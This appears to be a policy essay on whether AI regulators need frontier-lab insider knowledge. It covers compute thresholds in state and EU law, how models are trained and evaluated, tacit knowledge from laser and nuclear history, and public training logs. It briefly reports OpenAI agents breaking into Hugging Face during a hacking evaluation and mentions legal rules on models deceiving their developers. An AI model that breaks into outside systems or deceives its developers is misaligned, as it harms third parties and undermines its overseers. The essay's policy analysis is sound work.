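# Insider Knowledge of Frontier AI and General Technical Literacy in AI Policy

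## The question, and what general technical literacy covers

People who make AI policy can know the technology in two ways. General technical literacy is the understanding of machine learning that anyone can gain from textbooks, published papers and using public models. Insider knowledge is what an employee of a leading AI company knows about its most advanced systems that a well-read outsider does not. It consists of secret training methods, skill gained from doing the work, unpublished facts about particular models, and familiarity with how the company actually makes decisions. People in the field call companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind labs, and they call the most capable general-purpose models at a given time frontier models.

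Several governments now employ technical staff to monitor frontier models. The main US body is CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which began as the US AI Safety Institute and took the name CAISSI in autumn 2026. Britain has the AI Security Institute, or UK AISI. Its founding task, according to Reuel, Soder and colleagues in *Position* (2024), was to build "a body of evidence on the risks from advanced AI". The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees the makers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. How much insider knowledge these bodies, and the legislators and ministers they advise, need beyond general technical literacy affects whom to hire and what to demand of companies.

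### A number in a statute

Legislators have already had to decide whether a law on frontier AI should apply to every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. California adopted such a rule in September 2025, New York in December 2025 and Illinois in July 2026, and all three set the threshold at 10^26 operations, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. An operation is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25. Above it, the AI Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities", and the maker must notify the Commission. A recent executive order from the Trump administration, which sets up a voluntary scheme for frontier models, contains no figure and leaves the definition to the director of the National Security Agency.

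An official with general technical literacy can work out a good deal about such a rule. The figure measures how much arithmetic went into training. Capability tends to rise with that amount, but it also depends on the data and the methods, so compute (short for computing power) is a proxy. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) identifies the assumptions that five American governance proposals depend on, including the assumption that compute thresholds are a useful proxy for performance and risk. The official can also see why legislators like the proxy anyway. A developer can calculate the figure before training starts, when there is no model to test yet.

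The same official can predict that the capability of models at a fixed compute threshold will rise over time. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation, and Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* puts the doubling time for this efficiency at about 16 months. At that pace, a capability that took 10^26 operations when California passed its law would take half as many by January 2027 and an eighth as many, about 1.25 × 10^25, by September 2029. The rate is approximate, but even at half that speed, models as strong as those the legislature had in mind would eventually fall below the threshold.

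Technical literacy does not tell the official how many models are above the threshold today, and published accounts of the number disagree widely. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* puts it at zero and describes the threshold as "several orders of magnitude" above current training runs. Mondaq's article counts a handful in July 2026 and cites a projection of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, argued on 30 November 2026 against a proposed federal threshold of 10^25, which he said was about a hundred times below the leading models. That would put those models near 10^27. Training runs grow from year to year, so the accounts' different dates may explain part of the disagreement, but they are unlikely to explain all of it. The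 Brookings page describes a 2025 law, and if the threshold was several orders of magnitude above training runs then, they would have had to grow at least a hundredfold in about a year for even one model to cross it.

The law's reach depends on who is right. If no model crosses the threshold, it applies to no one, and if thirty do, it applies to companies well behind the frontier. Each lab knows whether its own models cross the threshold.

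California's officials must also keep revisiting the matter. An earlier version of the bill let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers it covered. Legislators removed that power, as the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted in its analysis, and instead told the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes every year, with the first recommendations due by 1 January 2027. The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, directs the department to aim for definitions that parties other than the developer can verify. Compute does poorly on that criterion, as attempts to estimate it show.

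The main alternative to counting operations is a financial threshold. According to *AI #179 Part 2*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, the federal FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Trahan and Obernolte, reserves its full licensing scheme for companies with very large revenue and spending on AI. California already combines the two measures, and its heaviest duties fall only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Revenue is much easier to check than a count of operations because accountants audit it, but it is a worse guide to what a model can do.

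### How a frontier model is made

Much of general technical literacy is knowing the stages a lab takes a model through, and what can go wrong or go unnoticed at each one.

**Data.** A lab starts by gathering text, computer code, images and other material from the web, books and licensed collections. Increasingly, it also adds material generated by earlier models. Staff filter out junk, remove duplicates and decide how much of each kind of material to include. Software then splits the text into tokens, short strings of characters that average about three-quarters of a word in English. A frontier model may train on tens of trillions of tokens.

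**Pretraining.** The model starts as a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, with random values. The training program gives it a stretch of text, has it predict the next token, measures the error, and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this across the whole data set, on many thousands of specialised chips, for weeks or months. The resulting model can continue any text fluently but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions.

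In **post-training**, the lab shapes this raw model into something usable. In supervised fine-tuning, it trains the model on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader may be a person, another model trained to imitate human preferences, or an automated check, such as whether a program runs. Reinforcement learning has taken a growing share of training compute, which has changed what a compute figure for a model means.

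**Evaluation.** Staff measure what the model can do and how it behaves. They run it on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. They also test for dangerous abilities, for instance in hacking or biology, and have people deliberately try to provoke harmful behaviour (red-teaming). UK AISI and CAISI also test some models before release, by agreement with the labs. Labs test intermediate versions throughout training and go back to post-training when they dislike the results.

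**Internal deployment** is a lab's own use of its models. Employees usually work with a model before its public release, especially on programming and research. Outsiders tend to overlook this stage, though a powerful model may already have wide access to the company's systems. California's law covers it in part. Large developers must describe how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use and send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments, by default every three months.

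A recent case shows how much a rule's effect depends on the stage at which it applies. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July during a test of their hacking ability. California's law did not cover the attack, and Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, calls that omission a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law's list of reportable incidents suggests why the attack was not covered. Three of the four entries require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The fourth concerns a model that deceives its own developer, but it excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it.

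**Release.** The lab finally offers the model to outsiders, either by running it as a service on its own computers or by publishing the weights for anyone to download. With a service, the lab can add filters, watch for misuse and withdraw access, but nobody can recall published weights. Labs commonly also publish a system card, a document that describes the model's abilities, the tests they ran and the safeguards they added.

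### What a literate official can do

General technical literacy is better defined by what a policymaker can do than by a list of topics, since people can recognise all the terms and still misjudge a claim. A technically literate policymaker can read a system card critically, say what a benchmark score shows, spot a weak evaluation, and estimate roughly how much compute went into a model. These tasks require only public knowledge.

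Reading a system card means asking who ran each test, on which version of the model, with the safeguards on or off, and how hard the testers tried. It also means noticing what is missing. California lets a developer cut material from its published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but the developer must describe the character of the cut and keep the full text for five years, so a literate reader knows there is something to ask for. Some kinds of information are missing across many developers. Bucknall (2025), in *An Overview of Technical AI Governance*, cites the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford project that scores developers on what they disclose. The average score was 89% for information on capabilities, 47% for risks, 31% for mitigations and 15% for the effects of models in use. He adds that the last score may be low partly because developers have no good way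 to measure those effects themselves.

Headlines usually imply more than a benchmark score shows. If a model scores 80% on a set of 200 questions, it answered 160 correctly with a particular phrasing, a given number of attempts, and tools either allowed or not. Chance alone gives that score a margin of about five and a half points either way, so a rival's 84% on the same questions is weak evidence that the rival is better. The score may also be too high if the questions, or close copies, were in the training data. And a model can do very well on exam questions about a job it could not do from start to finish.

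Most weak evaluations fail in ways that Bucknall lists. A test may lack validity, meaning that it does not measure what it is supposed to. For example, a multiple-choice quiz on viruses measures recall, which is little evidence of whether the model could guide a novice through laboratory work. Results may not replicate, because a lab has several versions of a model and small differences in hardware or software can change the outcome. Testers may have run too few trials, since each run costs money. A technically literate official will also watch for people treating a failed test as proof that a model lacks a dangerous skill. The model failed with the prompts, tools and time the testers gave it, and someone more persistent might get further.

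Bucknall's example of what happens without this kind of knowledge is watermarking, the hidden marking of AI output so that software can later recognise it. Policymakers took it up with enthusiasm a few years ago, although researchers had published doubts about whether anyone could build a mark that would survive deliberate removal. A person can defeat a mark in text by rewording the text.

### Estimating training compute

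The fourth task needs some arithmetic, and it ties literacy back to the 10^26 line. To process one token, a model multiplies each parameter by some number and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter. Working out how each parameter should change costs about twice as much again, or four more. The usual rule of thumb for pretraining follows:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

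Suppose a model has 500 billion parameters and trains on 30 trillion tokens. Then

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 operations.

That is nine times the EU's threshold and 10% below the American states' threshold. If the same model were trained on 34 trillion tokens, it would use 1.02 × 10^26 operations and exceed the states' threshold.

A second method starts from the hardware. It multiplies the number of chips by the top speed of each, the length of the run and the fraction of top speed that the chips achieve. Thirty thousand chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, running for 90 days at 40% of top speed, perform about 9.3 × 10^25 operations. When both methods give similar answers, an analyst can have some confidence in the result.

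Outsiders often lack the inputs for these estimates because labs rarely publish the parameter count, the number of training tokens, the number of chips or the length of the run for their leading models. Many models also use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only some of the parameters work on any one token, and the formula should count only those. If a tenth of the 500 billion parameters were active at a time, the estimate would fall to 9 × 10^24, below even the EU's threshold. An outsider who knew the model's total size but nothing about its design could therefore be wrong by a factor of ten.

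Post-training adds to the uncertainty. California counts the original training run plus any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications", so the model in the example would exceed the state's threshold if its developer spent slightly more than 10^25 operations on those steps. The formula leaves out this compute, and labs seldom disclose it.

California's statute sets the line, but the report it requires with a new model does not have to include compute, parameters or tokens. The report must give the developer's website and a means of contact, the release date, the languages and types of output, and the intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. Reuel and colleagues observed in 2024 that nobody had a method for verifying whether a company was training a large model, which would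 make reporting rules harder to enforce.

It is also not obvious what to count. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one, and the small model may inherit much of the large one's ability with a fraction of the compute. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025), New York's bill, as of October 2025, covered such models through a special clause that California's law lacked. Bucknall describes how officials and experts might settle such questions. The experts propose several ways of counting, the officials look at which models each would cover and find, for example, that they want only a handful, and the experts adjust their proposals. Literacy lets an official take part in this exchange but does not provide the list of models each option would cover.

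### The argument for insider knowledge

The missing inputs are facts that people inside labs have, which suggests bringing such people into government. The full argument for doing so has five premises.

1. Governing frontier AI requires insider knowledge.
2. Policymakers lack it.
3. Public sources do not supply it.
4. Lab alumni, meaning people who have worked at a lab and left, carry it.
5. It stays current long enough for government to use it.

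If all five conditions hold, government has a strong reason to hire lab alumni to work on policy. Narayanan and colleagues recommend setting out proposals this way because people who seem to disagree about a policy often disagree about an underlying condition that can be checked.

The opening premise is stronger than the familiar claim that regulators need technical expertise. Reuel and colleagues defend the familiar claim, arguing that governments need experts to set priorities, turn them into workable rules and enforce those rules. They cite the groundings of the Boeing 737. Engineers at the US aviation regulator did not fully understand the risks of the flight-control software involved in the crashes, so they classed it as low-risk and it received less scrutiny. One can accept this argument and still think that well-trained outsiders would have enough expertise, provided they had the right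 to ask for documents.

The claim that policymakers lack insider knowledge calls for similar caution. Four of the five proposals that Narayanan and colleagues examined assume that government has enough talent for technical tasks such as setting standards. If government lacks that talent, it could be short of technical literacy, insider knowledge or both. The remedies differ because a university can teach technical literacy, but only a lab can impart insider knowledge.

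The remaining premises concern supply. If public sources contained what government needs, officials could read them or pay someone to do so. If alumni had only part of it, such as the skills but not the current facts, government would have to get the rest by inspection or compulsory disclosure. And if their knowledge went out of date within months, a single round of hiring would help little, and government would need a steady flow of recent leavers or standing access to the labs.

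## Tacit knowledge, secrets and two kinds of expertise

People who want lab alumni in government often say that officials lack the labs' "tacit knowledge". The phrase comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, and he used it for knowledge that people have but cannot fully put into words, not for knowledge that insiders have and outsiders lack. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, started from skills such as cycling and swimming, which people can have without being able to explain how they stay upright or afloat. He later summarized this in *The Tacit Dimension* as "we can know more than we can tell".

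Polanyi explained this in terms of attention. He argued that we can describe whatever we attend to directly, but are unsure or ignorant of the things we merely rely on while attending to something else. A cyclist watches the road and relies on small adjustments that he never examines. He isn't withholding anything, and would explain them if he could.

### The laser that nobody could build from papers

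The best-known evidence that science depends on such knowledge comes from Harry Collins, a British sociologist. In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. The laboratory had run the first one in 1968 and kept it classified for two years. The device was small and cheap, and anyone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

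*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) studies seven British laboratories that, in the summer of 1971, had built a TEA laser or were trying to. Collins interviewed their staff and later visited the North American laboratories that had helped them. Several of the people he spoke to had tried to build the laser from written sources alone, and none had succeeded, although a considerable literature existed by the time he published. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or exchanged staff with one. Even after a visit, the first attempt often failed.

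The people who had working lasers did not know which features mattered. In Physics Today's *Q&A* with him, Collins gave the example of a builder who worked from a circuit diagram and would naturally stand a big, heavy capacitor on the bench. The wire from it to the top electrode was then too long, so its inductance (its opposition to sudden changes in current) was too high and the laser would not fire. A builder who had visited a working laboratory had seen the metal frame that held the capacitor up near the electrode, and copied it. Laboratories also passed on requirements that turned out to be unnecessary. One supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that builders had to machine them very precisely. One laboratory found this impossible. Another filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail,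 and both lasers worked.

Two of the people Collins interviewed had tried to learn to build the laser from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built one, and both attempts failed.

Secrecy also played a part. The British universities saw one another as competitors, and their scientists answered visitors' questions without volunteering anything, so visitors missed whatever they did not know to ask about. One scientist told Collins that he always gave the truth and nothing but the truth, "but not the whole truth". Collins acknowledges that his study therefore mixes two obstacles, tacit knowledge and secrecy. He also concedes that a new, experimental field suits his argument unusually well. Documents can also improve. A later article on the laser included scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, and an American group was trying to build from it, although they began by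 telephoning its authors to check the tolerances.

In a later case the delay was much longer. Western laboratories took about 20 years, until 1999, to repeat Russian physicists' measurement of how well sapphire sustains a vibration. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, attributes at least some of the delay to missing tacit knowledge. Pinch (2013) questions several of Collins's examples and the conclusions he bases on them.

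Collins's 2010 book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* distinguishes three kinds of tacit knowledge, each with a different obstacle to sharing it. People could put relational tacit knowledge into words but have not, because they are guarding it, do not realise that anyone needs it, or have never had occasion to explain it. The length of the laser's wire is an example, because one sentence can convey it once somebody has noticed that it matters. Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the body and brain. A physicist can write down the mechanics of balancing a bicycle, but no learner can ride by following the equations. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and individuals draw on it by taking part. According to Taber's review of the book, Collins likens the people in a society to the connected neurons of a single brain. His example of collective knowledge is riding in traffic, which requires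 a sense of what other road users expect.

Under this scheme, a guarded secret is one form of tacit knowledge. That is useful to a sociologist studying why knowledge doesn't spread, but it obscures a government's choice, because a government can demand a secret in writing but not a skill. In the strict sense, closer to Polanyi's, knowledge is tacit only if a willing and articulate person could not put all of it into a document.

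### Nuclear weapons

Knowledge that exists only in the people who practise it can die with them. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that if weapons design stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, later builders would have to reinvent nuclear weapons to some extent, even if they had every blueprint.

Part of the evidence comes from the wartime history of Los Alamos, described in a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*. By April 1943 physicists had the basic idea of an atomic bomb and much of the nuclear physics. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, told a colleague that building a bomb would be easy once there was enough plutonium. The first plan for the laboratory provided for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later it had a technical staff of around 3,000, who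 had needed to learn how to cast plutonium, mould explosives without cracks or bubbles, and set off a shell of explosive at every point almost simultaneously.

MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current or retired staff of weapons laboratories. By then designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, but they said the programs left out major pieces of physics and that only a nuclear test could finally check them. They had the most trouble predicting the effect of boosting, in which fusion gas enters a fission bomb as it begins to explode. The remaining evidence comes from the spread of the bomb. The Soviet and British programmes both set out to copy an American design, but in MacKenzie's account both looked more like reinvention.

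The Los Alamos history supports the argument less well than it first appears to. Much of the work those 3,000 people did was discovering facts, which can be written down. In 1944, for instance, they found that plutonium from reactors gave off stray neutrons at a much higher rate than the samples they had studied before. This finding, which ruined one of their two bomb designs, is now in print. The history shows that the textbook physics of 1943 was not enough, but it doesn't show how much of the other knowledge they needed was tacit.

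According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, managers at Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, ran an experiment in the 1960s in which they asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design a bomb using only unclassified material. The three produced a design, but they did not have to build it, and Los Alamos had most of its trouble with building.

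MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves concede that later builders would know that the task is possible and roughly how hard it is, could borrow skills from civilian nuclear power and conventional weapons, and might have easier routes to a crude bomb. Their interviewees also had a stake in the answer, since designers who say that only testing keeps their judgement sound are defending their own work. Spinardi (1998) accepts in *Nuclear Weapons Experts* that disagreement about such expertise parallels social interests.

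The United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992. Gusterson (2005) describes its weapons laboratories using simulated tests to teach a new generation of designers to maintain weapons they cannot detonate. Senior managers say that the stockpile's reliability ultimately depends on these scientists' judgement, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*. That judgement seems to have survived the end of testing, although nobody can be sure without a nuclear test.

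AI labs run training jobs constantly, so they are in no danger of forgetting how. But they face the same gap between knowing the theory and making a system work.

### Doing the work and talking about it

Officials have to judge what practitioners tell them, but they do not need to do the work themselves. Collins and his colleague Robert Evans call the ability this takes interactional expertise, which is the ability to discuss a field's work competently with those who do it. They distinguish it from contributory expertise, the ability to do the work. People acquire interactional expertise through long conversation with practitioners, and reading is not a substitute. *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) conjectures that someone who has only ever talked about a field can, in principle, become so fluent that no test in words alone would distinguish them from a practitioner.

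They test this with an imitation game modelled on Turing's test for machines. A judge who belongs to a group puts written questions to a real member and to someone pretending to be one, then says which is which. Early versions used colour-blind people, who have spent their lives among others who talk about colour, and people without perfect pitch, most of whom have seldom discussed it with those who have it. Collins and colleagues report in *Experiments with interactional expertise* (2006) that judges could not tell real members from pretenders with long exposure to the group's talk, but could pick out pretenders who lacked that exposure.

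Collins then took the test, posing as a gravitational-wave physicist, and passed. According to *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016), his contact with the field began in 1972, and he had spent nearly a decade deeply immersed in it before the test. The organisers banned mathematical questions, edited the answers to remove signs of personal style, and had the judges consider only the substance.

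An argument Collins had in 2000 with Barry Barish, who directed LIGO, a project to build gravitational-wave detectors four kilometres long, better shows how useful the ability is. A disaffected LIGO scientist had persuaded Collins that the team should study noise further before building. Barish answered that a 40-metre prototype had already brought the noise down to the required level, so the extra length would provide the remaining sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, which the large detectors would need to hold enough light. It had not, and Barish agreed that power recycling could introduce new sources of noise, though he called them technical and not fundamental.

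Kathryn Plaisance and Eric Kennedy objected in 2014 that the imitation game sets an impossibly high standard for most people who work alongside scientists. Collins and Evans reply that passing it was never a requirement, and that most of their results compare groups and reveal little about any individual. Rodrigo Ribeiro found that people with more exposure to the practical work understand it better. Collins replies that such people also hear more of the talk, which may be true but makes it impossible to tell whether they learned from the work or the talk. The conjecture is hard to test because a researcher would have to show that those who failed had every chance to learn the language, and that those who passed had learned from nothing else.

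The evidence is also about conversation and does not show that people who can talk fluently about a field make good decisions in it. Collins once tried to work out some principles of gravitational-wave data analysis for himself and ended up in a heated argument with the physicists. He and Evans call the attempt futile and perhaps misguided.

For most policymakers, interactional expertise is still the better target. Collins and Evans attribute it to peer reviewers, who have to judge work they did not do, and to managers of technical projects. Suppose a lab assures an official that a safety test on a small model also covers a larger one because only the scale has changed. The useful response is to ask, as Collins asked Barish, what else changed, perhaps the post-training or the tools the model can use. General technical literacy may not be enough to prompt that question. Collins and Evans warn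 that a clear explanation of a science leaves readers feeling they understand it when they do not. They also think fluency in a field fades without continuing contact with its specialists.

Some public servants need to be able to do the technical work themselves. The testers at CAISI and UK AISI are the clearest case, because a tester who cannot get a model to show its full ability will report that it is safer than it is. Testers therefore need contributory expertise in evaluation, though not in pretraining. An official who checks a compute estimate needs arithmetic more than either kind of expertise, and the organisers left arithmetic out of Collins's test.

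### What insider knowledge consists of

The four components of insider knowledge differ in how much of each a complete and honest document could pass on.

| Component | Example | What a document could pass on |
|---|---|---|
| Recipes | The mix of data in a training run | Nearly all of it |
| Craft | Sensing early that a training run is going wrong | Some of it |
| Private facts | What an unreleased model can do | All of it |
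| Organisational knowledge | Who can delay a release, and whether they would | Who has the power, but not whether they would use it |

Only craft and the informal part of organisational knowledge are strictly tacit, while recipes and private facts are secrets. The common phrase covers all four, which makes hiring look like the only remedy. A government could get the secrets by ordering a lab to hand them over, without employing anyone who had worked there. It cannot get craft this way, so it has to employ people who have it or let its own staff acquire it by doing similar work.

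Buck draws a similar distinction as an outsider in *How useful is the information you get*. He works at Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, and he thinks that what employees know about safety methods matters most. His main example is character training, the part of post-training that shapes a model's personality and values. Outsiders know very little about the leading companies' recipes for it. He also wants to know how people inside a company react to evidence that a model is misbehaving, and whether they would decide well under pressure. He says this is hard for an outsider to assess but "not actually secret", and especially hard to generalise from one company to another.

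Craft can become part of a recipe. The length of the laser's wire was part of a builder's unspoken practice until somebody noticed it, and then it became an instruction. Some of what lab staff now do by feel will probably become explicit in the same way. Conversely, a lab could hand over a recipe in good faith but leave out a step its staff take for granted, as the laser builders did with the frame. That problem is harder for a government to spot.

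### Four people

A government could use compulsory disclosure to give someone every internal document from a lab, even if that person had never run a training job. That person would know the lab's recipes, its private facts and how it officially works. They could tell whether a model crosses California's threshold and compare its test results with the lab's published system card, because neither task requires hands-on experience of training models.

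The document-holder will do worse when a lab's staff explain why something happened, for instance that a test gave odd results because the set-up was faulty. A commenter on Buck's post argues that passive access to everything inside a lab teaches less than running one's own experiments. The comment offers no evidence, but it fits well with the laser builders who learned from people with "all the particulars". The commenter accepts putting one's own questions to people who have run experiments as a substitute. The document-holder could do that if the lab had to make its engineers available as well as its files.

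Two years after leaving a lab, a training engineer has craft, which is the main thing she has that the files lack. Skills decay without practice, as MacKenzie notes, so it matters whether she has trained models since. Her recipes and private facts date from when she left. If that was late 2024, around when OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, she may never have worked on the methods that labs have since built on it. She probably still knows what questions to ask. Her knowledge of how the lab makes decisions is reliable only if she knows who still works there.

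Buck describes himself roughly as a researcher outside the labs who talks to lab staff every week. He guesses that a job inside a lab would be worth about as much to him as seeing two and a half months ahead. Someone in this position has interactional expertise and keeps it current, and also picks up some private facts and a good deal about how the companies work. But they know few recipes, and any craft they have comes from their own research on smaller models.

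Buck says that the researchers he knows through AI safety usually tell him only what their employers would approve of, although others sometimes let slip what sound like important secrets. The British laser scientists were also open with visitors only up to a point. One laboratory showed Collins equipment that it had kept from a visiting scientist, presumably, Collins thought, because he was not a competitor himself. An official doesn't compete with an AI lab either, but might write rules that bind it, so its staff may be more careful with an official than with Buck.

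A frontier lab's policy officer may know less about training models than a researcher who has never worked at such a lab. Her strength is organisational knowledge. She has seen how the company settles its position on a bill, who has to approve a release, and what happens when the safety team asks for more time. She may also know some private facts, such as a planned launch date. Unless she has sought out the engineers, she has no craft knowledge and knows few recipes, and her interactional expertise could be thin.

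Buck points out that labs restrict some information to certain employees. He estimates that a technical employee closes somewhat more than half of the knowledge gap between an outsider like him and the company's chief executive. A policy officer probably knows less than a technical employee about how models are trained and more about what the company intends to do.

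## What lab staff know about training, evaluating and scaling frontier models

A lab's technical staff train models, test them and decide how large the next one should be. Some of the knowledge they need is in published papers and manuals, some is in the lab's private files, and some comes only from doing the work.

### Training

Public accounts of training are better than outsiders might expect. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes how a team there trained SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, on 11 trillion tokens using 384 chips for about a month. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* adds the exact mixture of data. The leading labs keep such details to themselves. *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Goes Big* reports that OpenAI did not disclose the model's parameter count, architecture, training data or methods when it released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. *OpenAI Launches Cost-Effective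 Alternatives* reports the same omissions for GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

A full training run is too expensive to repeat, so a team first tests its choices on shorter or smaller runs, which engineers call ablations. Hugging Face's rule was to make no change without first testing that it helped, and the results were often unexpected. Published research had recommended making a quarter of the training data computer code to improve the model's general reasoning. When the team tried this, scores on English benchmarks fell. With 10% code the scores were no better than with none, and the team kept 10% only because it wanted the model to write programs.

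Labs cannot easily tell which results from a small training run will hold in a large one. A very small model may do poorly on several languages that a bigger one would learn easily, so a small test can favour the wrong data mixture. Hugging Face avoided this problem by testing mixtures on the full-size model for 50 to 100 billion tokens, less than 1% of the final run. This was practical because the model had only 3 billion parameters. A lab whose model is hundreds of times larger has to rely more on small runs, and on staff who remember which small-run results carried over last time.

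The SmolLM3 run still went wrong four times. Within hours of the start, training slowed sharply because the storage system was evicting data that the run still needed. The team moved the data, but the slowdowns continued. The program that feeds data to the chips was building an index that grew with the length of the run, and the trial runs had been too short to show it. The team switched to a different program. The loss curve, which tracks the model's average prediction error during training, then became noisier. The engineers remembered a shuffling bug from a few years earlier, checked for it, and found that the new program was reading long documents straight through, so one bad file could fill a whole batch.

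The last fault was harder to see because the loss curve looked normal. After about a trillion tokens, SmolLM3 was doing worse on benchmarks than its smaller predecessor had at the same stage. The model was too big for one chip, so the software split it in two, and both halves had started from the same random numbers when they needed different ones. The team fixed the fault within a day of noticing the gap and restarted training from the beginning.

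Anyone who reads the playbook now knows to check the random numbers, just as the laser builders could have learned from one sentence to keep the wire short. But the team found the fault through habits that are harder to sum up in a sentence. They had kept intermediate versions of the older model to compare with, and they had tested nearly everything else, so few possible causes remained. The playbook recommends both habits. It also calls training a "learning-by-doing discipline" and warns that "each new run finds a fresh way to surprise you". In the lecture *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs*, Tunstall, one of the engineers involved, adds that most of the decisions that mattered never reach the final paper.

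Larger runs bring more hardware failures and more instability. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes how Meta trained a model with 175 billion parameters on 992 chips. Over two months, hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts and the replacement of more than 100 machines. The loss also rose sharply several times and did not come down by itself. The team learned to go back to an earlier saved version and lower the learning rate, which sets how far each step adjusts the parameters. They noticed that two other internal readings became abnormal at the same moments and used them to choose a safe restart point. They also tried a different optimisation method mid-run, but progress stalled and they changed back.

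Meta published the OPT logbook as well as the paper. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a later family of open models, notes that developers rarely release such complete logs. OPT is old and was far from the best model even in 2022, but the log is still useful because it records the decisions that failed.

Some of this skill has since moved into software. At a course in August 2026, Argonne National Laboratory (2026), a US government research centre, taught a check for silent changes in training code. Its engineers keep their own copy of a public training program and merged outside updates into it 46 times in seven weeks. Any of these updates could have altered the random numbers. After each merge they run 50 training steps with the randomness fixed, and they accept the update only if the loss, the size of the adjustments and the peak memory use match the previous results exactly.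 This catches changes in behaviour, but would miss a fault that was there from the start, as Hugging Face's was. *AutoTrainess* (2026), a system in which an AI agent improves language models, has written instructions that require the agent to log what prompted each iteration, the settings and the result. Engineers keep such logs by habit, but the agent must still judge which entries point to a problem.

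### The GPT-4.5 run

OpenAI has published no comparable log, but in April 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, recorded a conversation about GPT-4.5 with three of the staff who built it. Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, has transcribed long passages, and Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5* provides notes with quotations. Work on the model began about two years before its release and included a year of preparation for training, with several very large trial runs. OpenAI still started the training run with problems unresolved.

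During the run, staff spent much of their time watching loss curves. Altman asked how often a curve that looked really bad turned out to be fine, and was told "probably about half the time". The speaker added that if it were less, they would not be looking closely enough. With so many false alarms, nobody could write down a reliable rule for reading the curves, which one team member compared to "reading tea leaves".

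One fault took a long time to find. It crashed the run at random, once every hundred or every thousand steps, which Lockwood's transcript describes as "something very easy to dismiss". The engineers voted on several theories, and the right one got the fewest votes. The cause was torch.sum, a function that adds numbers in PyTorch, a free software library that much of the industry uses. OpenAI mostly ran its own faster routines and used PyTorch's only in unusual cases, so its run reached a part of the code that most users never touch. One correction fixed several problems that had seemed unrelated. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* describes the fault as a silent error in the results, but the speaker described a crash.

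The vote suggests that craft is more than sound intuition, because some of the most experienced people in the world took part and their collective guess was wrong. They found the fault because they would not accept an unexplained crash and somebody went through the code. OpenAI has published an article about a similar case in its data systems. Engineers there had assumed that a series of crashes had one cause, and examined a few closely without success. They then collected data on all of them, as an epidemiologist would, and found two causes. One machine's processor was doing arithmetic incorrectly, and a widely used library had contained a bug for 18 years. A government team can adopt that approach from the article without hiring anyone.

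Altman also asked how few people could retrain GPT-4 with what OpenAI had learned since, and the estimate was five to ten. GPT-4.5 had taken hundreds of people and almost all of OpenAI's effort, according to remarks quoted by Deciphr AI. The estimate is informal and the two models differ in size, so the numbers do not measure progress directly. Weights & Biases attributes the reduction to the system OpenAI built for GPT-4.5, which made retraining the older model easier and more stable. Hugging Face, which is outside the leading labs, similarly guesses that two or three people with enough chips could now pretrain a model like Meta's Llama 3, which came out in 2024.

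If these guesses are even roughly right, software now does most of what took a large team's skill in 2023. That weakens the case for hiring lab alumni for their training skills in general, because the software stays behind when an engineer leaves. Someone who left OpenAI would know what the tools were for but would have to find or build substitutes, some of which are free. The guesses do not apply to the newest models. OpenAI could not have trained GPT-4.5 with the system it used for GPT-4, because the run needed more chips than any one cluster had and the engineers had to spread it over several. Each large increase in scale has so far created problems that no existing tool handled, and the people who have just solved them have skills that nobody else has yet.

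### Testing

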